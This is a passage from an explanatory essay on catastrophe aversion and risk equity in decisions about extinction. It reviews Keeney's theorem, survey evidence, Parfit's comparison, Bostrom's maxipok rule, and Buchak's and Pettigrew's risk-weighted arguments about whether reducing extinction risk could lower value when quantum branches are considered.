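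If one death counts as a loss of 1 and two deaths as a loss of b, the expected loss is 0.500 + 0.125b before the change to the fairer arrangement and 0.469 + 0.141b after it. The change lowers the expected loss only if b is less than 2, so anyone who wants equal risks has to regard the second death as less bad than the first.

The theorem has a stranger consequence for the 1,000 people. If one named person is certain to die and the rest are safe, an equity-minded planner would rather give everyone a separate 1 in 1,000 risk. If she judges only by the number of deaths, she must then prefer an uncertain number of deaths to exactly one. She must therefore also prefer the separate risks to a fair draw that chooses one victim, even though the draw already gives everyone the same risk. Equity no longer supports her preference, but a utility function based only on the death toll assigns the same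 value to the draw as to the certain death of a named person.

For settlements, equalising the risks conflicts with maximising the chance that anyone survives. If two planets face risks of 1/2 and 1/4, equalising them lowers that chance from 87.5% to 85.9%. Someone counting on survivors to resettle the other planet should therefore leave the risks unequal.

### When equal risks need not mean more deaths together

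Keeney assumed that the risks are independent both before and after the change. Bernard and colleagues drop this assumption and compare several ways two people could each end up with a risk of 3/8.

| Individual risks | Correlation | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3/8 each | 0 | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| 3/8 each | −0.07 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
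| 3/8 each | −0.6 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 3/8 each | 1 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

If the correlation falls to about −0.07, equalising the risks makes no difference to the distribution of deaths. If it falls further, equal risks are less catastrophic than the unequal ones. More generally, let the old risks be p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the larger, and let r be their correlation. Moving an amount d from the first person to the second gives new risks p₁′ and p₂′. The deaths become more catastrophic exactly when the new correlation is above

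r* = [r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) − d(p₁ − p₂ − d)] / √(p₁′(1 − p₁′)p₂′(1 − p₂′))

The second term in the square brackets is the increase in the product of the two risks, which is 1/64 in the example. The correlation must fall far enough to cancel this increase. With r equal to zero and a denominator of 15/64, the critical value is −1/15.

Keeney's conflict therefore remains whenever the correlation stays the same or rises. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which might reduce the differences between good and bad drivers, but a software fault could also make every car crash on the same day. Individual risks would then be more equal and more closely correlated.

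In *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008) imagine a coming hurricane that could destroy either of two equally large cities, but not both. Suppose each city has a 10% chance of being destroyed. The government can protect one city completely and leave the other at 10%, or divide its budget and reduce the risk to 5% for each. Either way, there is a 10% chance that half the population dies. Dividing the budget therefore makes the risks equal without making the deaths any more catastrophic, because the hurricane never strikes both cities.

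With three people, the variance of the number of deaths can rise even as the chance that everyone dies falls to zero. Bernard and colleagues start with risks of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and no correlation between any pair. All three people die with probability 1/8. After a transfer of risk, each person has a risk of 1/2 and the pairs are still uncorrelated, but now either nobody dies, with probability 1/4, or exactly two people do. The variance has risen from 0.625 to 0.75, which would usually count as more risk, yet somebody always survives. Variance is therefore not a reliable substitute for the probability of extinction when a planner wants to protect a group from dying out.

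### What people prefer

The first test of Keeney's theory used nearly the same choice as the one in the opening table. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), a technical note in *Operations Research*, 100 of 118 participants preferred the certain loss of one unidentified life in a group of 100 people to an independent 1-in-100 risk for each person. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin later repeated the test and got the opposite result, with 42 of 53 participants preferring the independent risks.

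Most later evidence agrees with Keller and Sarin. ICSI's *Catastrophe aversion* (2016), a literature review from a French institute for industrial safety, found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In an earlier study, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large ones would have prevented more deaths on average. When Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 23% wanted to spend a fixed safety budget on preventing large accidents.

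A later study of road accidents allows a rough estimate of how strong this preference is. Christoph Rheinberger modelled the badness of an accident as the number of deaths raised to some power, and estimated the power at 0.84. On that estimate, an accident that kills 100 people is about 48 times as bad as one that kills one person, whereas it would be 100 times as bad if every death counted equally.

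Wording can reverse which option people prefer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to exactly 400 deaths, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it described them as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. In a later version that mentioned both, 43% chose the certain result. It is hard to infer a settled attitude to catastrophes from answers that change this much.

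Some of the evidence also concerns unequal risks between people rather than losses falling together. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders and a limited supply of serum. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while larger doses for half of them would leave 50 people at 5% and the other 50 at 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which is the more catastrophic option by Keeney's reasoning. But ten people die on average either way, and the variance of the death toll is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones. The participants were surely responding to the difference between a 5% and a 15% risk, not to the tiny difference in variance.

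The kind of danger matters as well. A Japanese study of electricity generation found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents, and 22 senior French officials responsible for safety were strongly averse to catastrophe. In Rheinberger's road study, participants said the authorities should be held accountable for repeated small accidents, but they treated rare large ones as bad luck. Such judgements of blame could lead people to prefer either many small accidents or one large one, even if they have no view on whether deaths are worse when they happen together.

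Nearly all of these questions involve fewer than 1,000 lives, with billions of other people surviving. They measure how people feel about a second or a three-hundredth death, but the chance that anyone survives depends on whether the last person dies. The surveys are therefore evidence against a general dislike of losses that fall together, but they leave open whether people would make an exception for extinction.

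### Theories of social welfare

Philosophers and economists have also asked whether a society should be catastrophe averse. Gajdos and colleagues describe a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that exactly two passengers survive, or put all four in the lifeboat, which then has a 50% chance of sinking. Each passenger has a 50% chance of dying either way. Gajdos and colleagues allow three attitudes: avoiding the catastrophe, preferring that the passengers share one fate, or considering only the expected number of deaths.

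Common theories of welfare support the third attitude. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares several of them. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, so each death counts the same however many others there are. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are badly off, applied either to each person's prospects before the event or to their condition afterwards. Both versions then add up the results person by person, so a second death still counts as much as the first.

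Bunching matters only if a theory applies a further function to the total for each outcome. Adler and colleagues show that a concave function, one that rises more slowly as more people survive, produces catastrophe aversion. They also discuss a proposal by the economist Marc Fleurbaey that has the opposite effect. It values each outcome at the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the theory gives priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's well-being, an outcome in which half the passengers survive has an average weighted value of 0.5. Everyone would need a well-being of 0.25 to give the same average, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The certain survival of two passengers is therefore worth 0.25, while the overcrowded boat is worth 0.5.

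This is the power function with an exponent of 2, at which people want branches to share the same fate. So if we treat people in different branches as members of one society and dislike inequality between them, we have a reason not to split decisions. Many people reject Price's will because it gives one child less than the others, which suggests a similar attitude to branches.

### Predictable and unpredictable deaths

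Governments may neglect catastrophes without having decided that deaths matter less when they happen together. A decision can put lives at risk without anyone knowing whose they are. People usually take more care to protect these "statistical lives" when they can predict the number of deaths than when the most likely number is zero but there is a small chance of many, according to *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017).

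One reason is that low probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to underestimate them. Another is that decision-makers can gain by acting as if the probabilities were even lower. For instance, a company that would go bankrupt after an accident that killed ten people has no additional financial reason to prevent one that would kill a thousand. Lipsitch and colleagues find no ethical reason to treat the two kinds of life differently. They call the neglect a market failure and suggest correcting it through regulation or compulsory liability insurance.

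They also point out that deaths that no single decision-maker can predict may be predictable for society as a whole. Imagine 1,000 laboratories, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Although each laboratory will probably have a safe year, the country can expect to lose an average of 1,000 lives a year. This reasoning doesn't help with extinction in a single world, because extinction can happen only once and would leave no insurer to pay.

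With many worlds, though, it does apply to risks that depend on quantum events. A 1% quantum risk of extinction is unpredictable for the people who face it, but it will certainly destroy 1% of the branch weight. If there is no ethical difference between predictable and unpredictable deaths, this risk is exactly as bad as a 1% risk from an unknown fact shared by every branch. That supports measuring risk by the expected surviving share, although someone who rejects the premise in the case of extinction won't accept the conclusion.

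### Are the last survivors special?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and he expected most people to disagree. According to The Psychologist, his reason was that even a tiny fraction of humanity could continue civilisation for millions of years.

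A maximiser of expected value can accept Parfit's claim that losing the last 1% of people is worse than losing the other 99%, because his reason is about the people who would live later. The claim therefore doesn't specifically support measuring risk by the chance that anyone survives. It also depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and, without a catastrophe, 10¹⁶ more would live in the future, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called conservative. Let s be the chance that the surviving 1% recover that whole future. The expected loss from a war that kills 99% is then about 8 × 10⁹ + (1 − s) × 10¹⁶ lives, and killing the rest adds about s × 10¹⁶. The second loss is greater only if s is more than about one half. Someone who thinks the survivors would probably never recover should agree with the people Parfit expected to disagree with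 him, who think the first loss is greater.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction. It replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and reduced the 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which of the two differences was greater. The table gives the percentage of this group who chose the difference between 80% and 100%, a response the paper calls finding extinction uniquely bad.

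| Version of the question | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Any humans who survive go on to a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

The British study had 1,251 participants and the American one 855. Among 196 Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77% in the version with the good future. In a small sample of people who regarded existential risk as the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%. Among members of the public, every increase was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample.

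Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long term. The zebra and sterilisation versions support the first point, because they make participants think less about billions of human deaths, and the reminder supports the second. The jump in the last row is harder to interpret. Participants were told that the future will be free of war, crime and sadness, but also that humanity returns to its original size after the 80% catastrophe, which the basic version doesn't mention. Some may have changed their answers because they no longer doubted that the survivors would recover, and the calculation above shows that such a doubt can be decisive.

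The results also give little evidence that many people place special value on having some survivors rather than none. The basic version should have revealed that view, since it contrasts the survival of a fifth of humanity with the survival of nobody, but three quarters or more of those who answered thought the loss of the first 80% was the greater difference. Someone could still give the survival of humanity a considerable bonus and answer the same way, because the question only asks which difference is greater. If the value of a future is the surviving share plus a bonus k for any survivors, losing the first 80% reduces that value by 0.8 and losing the last 20% reduces it by 0.2 + k. A person who valued futures this way would judge the second loss greater only if k were above 0.6.

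Later research confirms that most people think extinction would be bad. In an initial study by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of 183 Americans said so. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports 66% and 69% in two American samples and 70% in a Chinese one. The new studies deal with how likely extinction is and how much priority it deserves, and Parfit's comparison does not seem to have been independently replicated as of 2026.

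Coleman and colleagues found that the priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. When they asked about extinction alone, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but said it would have to be 30% for extinction to be the top priority.

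An experiment with 1,000 people tested a way to close this gap. Half of them first considered how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million would die for that risk to deserve top priority. Their median threshold for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others, but they gave extinction no higher priority when they compared it directly with other issues. Training in expected value didn't change people's priorities either. So the public's priorities don't follow from its own estimates and thresholds, and they are weak evidence for any of the three criteria.

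### Which reasons apply to branches?

Some reasons for catastrophe aversion depend on contact between those who die and those who survive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the certain death of 200 people with a one in a million chance that 200 million people die. The expected loss is the same, but he thinks the second danger deserves priority, because losing two thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. A country might well collapse after such a loss. But when people die out in branches that hold two thirds of the total weight, life in the other branches goes on as before.

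The US president and vice president travel separately so that one of them will be left to govern. Continued government, like rebuilding, requires survivors who can take over from those who died.

Grief, by contrast, is a reason to prefer that losses fall together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective but not which one. Each person's risk is 25% whether they travel together or separately. Schelling thought they should take the same plane, because then nobody is likely to be left bereaved. Gajdos and colleagues add that most people would rather not die alone. Neither consideration bears on whether branches should share a fate. Nobody in a surviving branch misses the people in another, and people who die when their branch is destroyed die with everyone around them, whatever happens elsewhere.

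Risk equity is barely relevant to a quantum coin either, since everyone alive before the split has successors in both halves, and decorrelating the halves changes nobody's share of the risk.

One reason to care whether at least one branch survives does not depend on contact between branches. When Coleman and colleagues asked people why extinction would be bad, the loss of all human progress was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly. That loss is not complete if mathematics, music and everything else humanity has made still exist in another branch. This can matter to someone who values the existence of these things, apart from anybody's enjoyment of them. The participants were presumably thinking of a single world, so their answers don't show that they would be content with survival in a different one.

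A thought experiment can separate this value from a general aversion to bunched losses. Suppose two worlds have equal populations and are sealed off from each other, so no one can learn of, mourn, govern or replace people in the other world. In the first case, there is a 50% chance that both worlds die out and a 50% chance that both survive. In the second, exactly one world will die out, with each equally likely to do so. Each person's risk is 50% in both cases, but someone might still prefer that exactly one world survive.

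If there is also a third world of the same size that is completely safe, humanity is guaranteed to exist somewhere. She should then become indifferent if that is all she cares about, but keep her preference if she dislikes bunched losses in general. With a square-root utility, for example, the shared risk has an expected utility of about 0.79 and the certain loss of one world about 0.82.

Quantum branches resemble the version with the safe third world, because some tiny part of the weight will almost always survive. The special value of humanity existing at all also applies to branches, but it gives almost no reason to randomise a decision between them. General catastrophe aversion would give such a reason, but the usual arguments for it depend on contact between the people affected, and most of the surveys suggest that people don't have this aversion even to deaths in one world.

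## What if some of the surviving futures are bad?

The chance that some branch survives and the share of branches that survive are the same whether the survivors are enslaved or free and happy. Expected value also depends on how good the survivors' lives are, so an intervention can make survival more likely and still lower the expected value of the future.

Suppose the possible futures are miserable survival (worth −1), extinction (worth 0) and happy survival (worth +1). Suppose also that either all branches survive or none do, so the chance that any branch survives and the expected share that survives both equal the ordinary probability of survival. Three projects would each raise that probability from 30% to 50%.

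| | Miserable survival | Extinction | Happy survival | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shelters | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Strict controls | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Dictatorship | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The survival criteria approve of all three projects equally. Expected value approves of the shelters and rejects the other two.

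Expected value here is the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of the surviving futures. The survival criteria use only the chance of survival. Someone who looked only at the average value would reject even the shelters, because they lower it slightly, from 0.33 to 0.32.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule takes some account of quality. Under it, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, so happy survival is the only OK outcome in the table. The dictatorship lowers the chance of an OK outcome from 20% to 15%, so someone following maxipok would reject it.

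But the strict controls pass maxipok's test because they raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 25%, even though expected value falls to zero. The rule treats misery and extinction as equally bad, so the 15-percentage-point rise in the chance of misery doesn't count against the controls. Like the chance that some branch survives, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the expectation of a step function, which here equals 1 for outcomes that avoid catastrophe and 0 for the rest.

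Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. He offers maxipok as a rule of thumb. He expects it to work, and the idea of existential risk to be most useful, if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He finds this plausible because extinction is all or nothing, and because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. If so, a person can ignore differences among the good futures and concentrate on reaching one of them.

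The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, think those differences are too large to ignore. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) expects that a surviving humanity would probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. Forethought's essay series calculates expected value as the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. Suppose the chance is 80% and the value is 10% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise the expected value from 0.08 to 0.10. Raising the value of the future to 15% instead would raise the expected value to 0.12.

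*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives an example in which maxipok does harm. Terrorists can make weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. But it would entrench authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok favours the government, although expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95.

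They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, with the subscript b for doing nothing and x for the action. The change in expected value is

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the other futures better. For the world government, these are +0.01 and −0.05. With a 5% loss of value, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

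The formula gives every catastrophe the same value, zero, so it shares a weakness with maxipok. It scores the strict controls at +0.05, when they actually lower expected value by 0.10. A full account needs a third term for how bad the catastrophes are.

### Do good futures differ much in value?

Maxipok would be a good guide to expected value if, whatever we did, nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it.

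Bostrom suggests that good civilisations converge, as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind. The future could then have almost any value, depending on what he wanted.

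Another argument is that value may have a low upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoiled Earth seem to have much of the value that any future could have, so most futures without a catastrophe might come close to the limit. But badness seems to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If a good future around one star is nearly as good as possible, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. If the probability of such a hell were greater than about one in 10²², humanity's survival would then have negative expected value, and extinction would be better by that measure.

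The third argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any other likely use, so any future not devoted to it would be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may follow the same pattern.

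Even if the best use of resources is far better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some of them may use their part well. The value of the future could then be anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one commenter thought that such a division would support Dichotomy if there were enough groups, because good and bad ones would average out. If each group is equally likely to use its resources well or waste them, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the well-used share is 35 percentage points with two groups but only 0.05 percentage points with a million. The share is then predictable, but actions taken before the division could still change it. Raising every group's chance of using its resources well from 50% to 60% would raise the expected share by 10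 percentage points.

Maxipok might also be right if the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe fade with time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support only a rule to keep civilisation going, because a tyranny would fade too. They also doubt that all these effects would fade, since advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against much stronger attackers. They think some arrangement of this kind is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

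Owen Cotton-Barratt objects, in a comment collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, that a rule of thumb cannot be false. The test is whether it gives good answers more often than other rules people might actually follow, and one failure does not settle that. He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible. Most ways of locking in a worse future may leave less than 10% of the value the future would otherwise have had. Those would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok already means avoiding them. On this view, the world government is an unusual case because it reduces the future's value by only 5%. Neither side has evidence about how common such cases are.

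Another commenter pointed out that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Maxipok ignores how bad the bad futures are. Another theory gives them more weight than expected value does. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care more about the worse possible results of a choice than their probabilities suggest. Let x₁ be the worst result, x₂ the next worst, and so on up to the best, xₙ. Let Pₖ be the probability of a result at least as good as xₖ. The risk-weighted expected utility of an option is

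REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the value of the worst result and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for a quarter of its full value, and the person is risk averse.

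*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates the theory with Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the one before. She can see 49 new species for certain, or take a 50% chance of seeing 100. The gamble is worth 50 on average, but with r(p) = p² it is worth 25, so she takes the 49.

Valuing the second fifty birds less than the first might explain Sheila's preference, but some preferences do not fit expected utility with any set of values. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) gives the standard example, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet often also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $1 million is worth 1 and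 nothing is worth 0, expected utility allows the first preference only if $5 million is worth less than 1.1, and the second only if it is worth more. With r(p) = p², both preferences are consistent as long as $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99.

This can reverse a verdict about survival. For example, with r(p) = p², the shelters from the opening table lower the risk-weighted value from −1 + 0.90² + 0.20² = −0.15 to −1 + 0.83² + 0.33² = −0.20.

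| | No project | Shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of misery | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Weight on misery | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Probability of happiness | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Weight on happiness | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Chance of survival | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Expected value | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Risk-weighted value | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The shelters improve the chance of survival, the chance of an OK outcome and the expected value, yet this person rejects them. She would rather have certain extinction, which is worth 0, than either option. With risk functions of the form pᵏ, the verdict on the shelters changes at a k of about 1.52. An expected-value maximiser would also reject the shelters if she thought misery was more than about 1.86 times as bad as happiness was good.

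### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to challenge longtermists, who give priority to the long-run future and usually want to reduce the risk of extinction. In his model, one unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. The long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time. The last column gives the weight of each future when the risk function is p¹·⁵.

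| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

He imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value, and the Quiet End Foundation subtracts about as much. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness adds only about 7,000 years of life.

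With the risk function p¹·⁵, the order reverses. The Happy Future Fund lowers the risk-weighted value by about 9 million units, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount. The miserable future gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one, even though the happy one is a hundred times more likely. Reducing the chance of extinction makes both futures more likely, and the greater weight on misery makes the overall effect negative.

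This takes only moderate risk aversion. Someone with this risk function would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new birds about as much as seeing 35 for certain. In Pettigrew's model, the ranking of the two charities reverses at an exponent of about 1.41. Buchak suggests that a reasonable person might give the worse half of the possibilities up to about five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds to an exponent of nearly 2.6.

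Pettigrew finds that his result holds for any initial probability of extinction, and for larger and smaller effects of the donation. It is more sensitive to the value and likelihood of the two extreme futures. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. At an exponent of 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation still ranks first as long as they multiply the value of the happy future by no more than about 2.5.

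The probability of the miserable future matters as much. At the same exponent, the order changes back if that probability is below about one in 24 million, less than half of Pettigrew's figure. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought vast numbers of people would be unlikely to live lives worse than death if they were free to end them, unless someone created suffering as a threat. But the people Pettigrew imagines, enslaved by a small oligarchy, might not have that freedom. He also mentions the suffering of farm animals, which don't have it.

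So far the argument applies only to people who are risk averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a story about eight hikers roped together on a mountain. Their leader must choose between descending safely and climbing on, which risks a fall that would badly injure the whole group. She can't consult them, but she knows that five would climb on and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should descend. He concludes that when a choice might harm others, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious, for example by taking a weighted average of their risk functions. Most people seem to be risk averse, and future people probably will be too. Even someone with no aversion to risk might therefore have to prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

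Pettigrew presents this as a challenge, not a recommendation. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value or with judging acts by their consequences. He takes no position himself, writing of the overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know." He hopes that readers will think harder about risk, not that they will change where they donate.

### Whose attitude to risk?

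In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If those attitudes are only personal judgements about how to pursue one's goals, they don't show what is good for anyone. A legal guardian or an elected representative may have to follow them, but other people usually don't have to.

If the attitudes do reflect what is good for people, a different problem arises. Ann and Bob both have the preferences of the Allais paradox, and a government must choose between two policies.

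| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann small, Bob large | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
| Second policy | Ann large, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it makes her small benefit certain. Bob prefers it because he would rather have a 1% chance of a large benefit than a 2% chance of a small one. Yet whatever happens, the two policies provide the same benefits to different people, and an impartial government should not care who receives them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising way to resolve this conflict is to deny that attitudes to risk reflect what is good for people.

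They also explain the hikers' case differently. They argue that the leader should descend because she has a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This duty explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious the patient is. It also explains why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of cash. Pettigrew can allow the ticket only by limiting his principle to choices that might cause harm.

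Mogensen starts from the opposite assumption, that we should respect other people's attitudes to risk, and argues that Pettigrew's method does not. When every affected person prefers the first policy, respecting them seems to require choosing it. Pettigrew's method adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and only then applies a risk function. The totals for the two policies are always the same, so the method ranks them equally. To respect people's attitudes, we would have to calculate the risk-weighted value of each policy for each person and then combine the results.

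Pettigrew replies that we need to justify only the risk function to other people, because our theory of the good settles how to value the outcomes. Mogensen answers that someone concerned only with good outcomes has no reason to single out other people's risk functions. If the reason is respect, choosing the second policy against everyone's wishes is disrespectful.

We can't work out a policy's value for each person when the policy affects who will exist. Someone who will be born only if humanity survives has no level of welfare in the futures where it doesn't, so the formula has no number to use for her. We could count her welfare there as zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who never exist could have a level of welfare. We could consider only people who will exist whatever happens, but that would leave out almost everyone in the long-run future. He concludes that no known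 method both respects people's attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when populations vary.

Our choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a couple can have a child in their turbulent twenties, who may be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or they can have a different child in their thirties, who will certainly be satisfied but will grow up to love risk. Judged by the attitude of whichever child they have, the couple should have chosen differently, since a cautious person would favour waiting and a risk-lover would favour the earlier gamble. They could judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, but then they might have to raise a child in a slightly worse place just because people who grow up there mind risk less.

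These objections weaken the claim that everyone must act as if they were risk averse, but a longtermist who is risk averse herself and accepts Pettigrew's values and probabilities still faces his conclusion.

### Making misery less likely

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also have a reply for her, which is that anyone mainly concerned about a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. For the same reduction in the risk of misery, making good futures more likely is always better than making extinction more likely. In the opening example without any project, the risk-weighted value is −0.15. Moving five percentage points of probability from misery to extinction raises it to −0.06, while moving them to happy survival raises it to −0.04.

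A campaign for extinction could also make misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that everyone would ever agree to stop having children, and a violent or destructive attempt that failed would leave the survivors worse off. Reducing the risk of misery directly would probably help people alive today too.

Pettigrew anticipates part of this reply by letting both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future there is. At an exponent of 1.5, fairly modest improvements put the Happy Future Fund ahead. At an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation still wins when the improvements make the happy future 18 times as likely relative to the miserable one. But if both charities can improve the future, a third could spend all its money on doing so, which is the alternative Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recommend.

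Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which risk aversion leads to a strange choice about timing. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, and otherwise both will become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth −2 for one planet, so a risk-averse person would rather have both planets empty. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a 50% chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Dying out now leaves the other planet's gamble, worth −2. Waiting is worth −15.5, even though it might prevent the gamble she finds unacceptable, because the new middle result, two empty planets, takes more weight from the best result than from the worst. They leave open whether this justifies abandoning Buchak's theory.

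### When some branches are miserable

All these calculations assume that every branch shares the uncertainty. Suppose instead that the probabilities in the shelter example are known branch weights. With the shelters, it is then certain that miserable branches have 17% of the weight and happy branches have 33%. For someone who values a whole future by its weighted sum, the shelters are certain to raise its value from 0.10 to 0.16. Buchak's formula gives a certain result its ordinary value, so even a very risk-averse person should approve of the shelters. For the same reason, Pettigrew's reversal disappears if his probabilities are known weights. Someone could apply the risk function to the branch weights, but Wallace's theorem rules this out.

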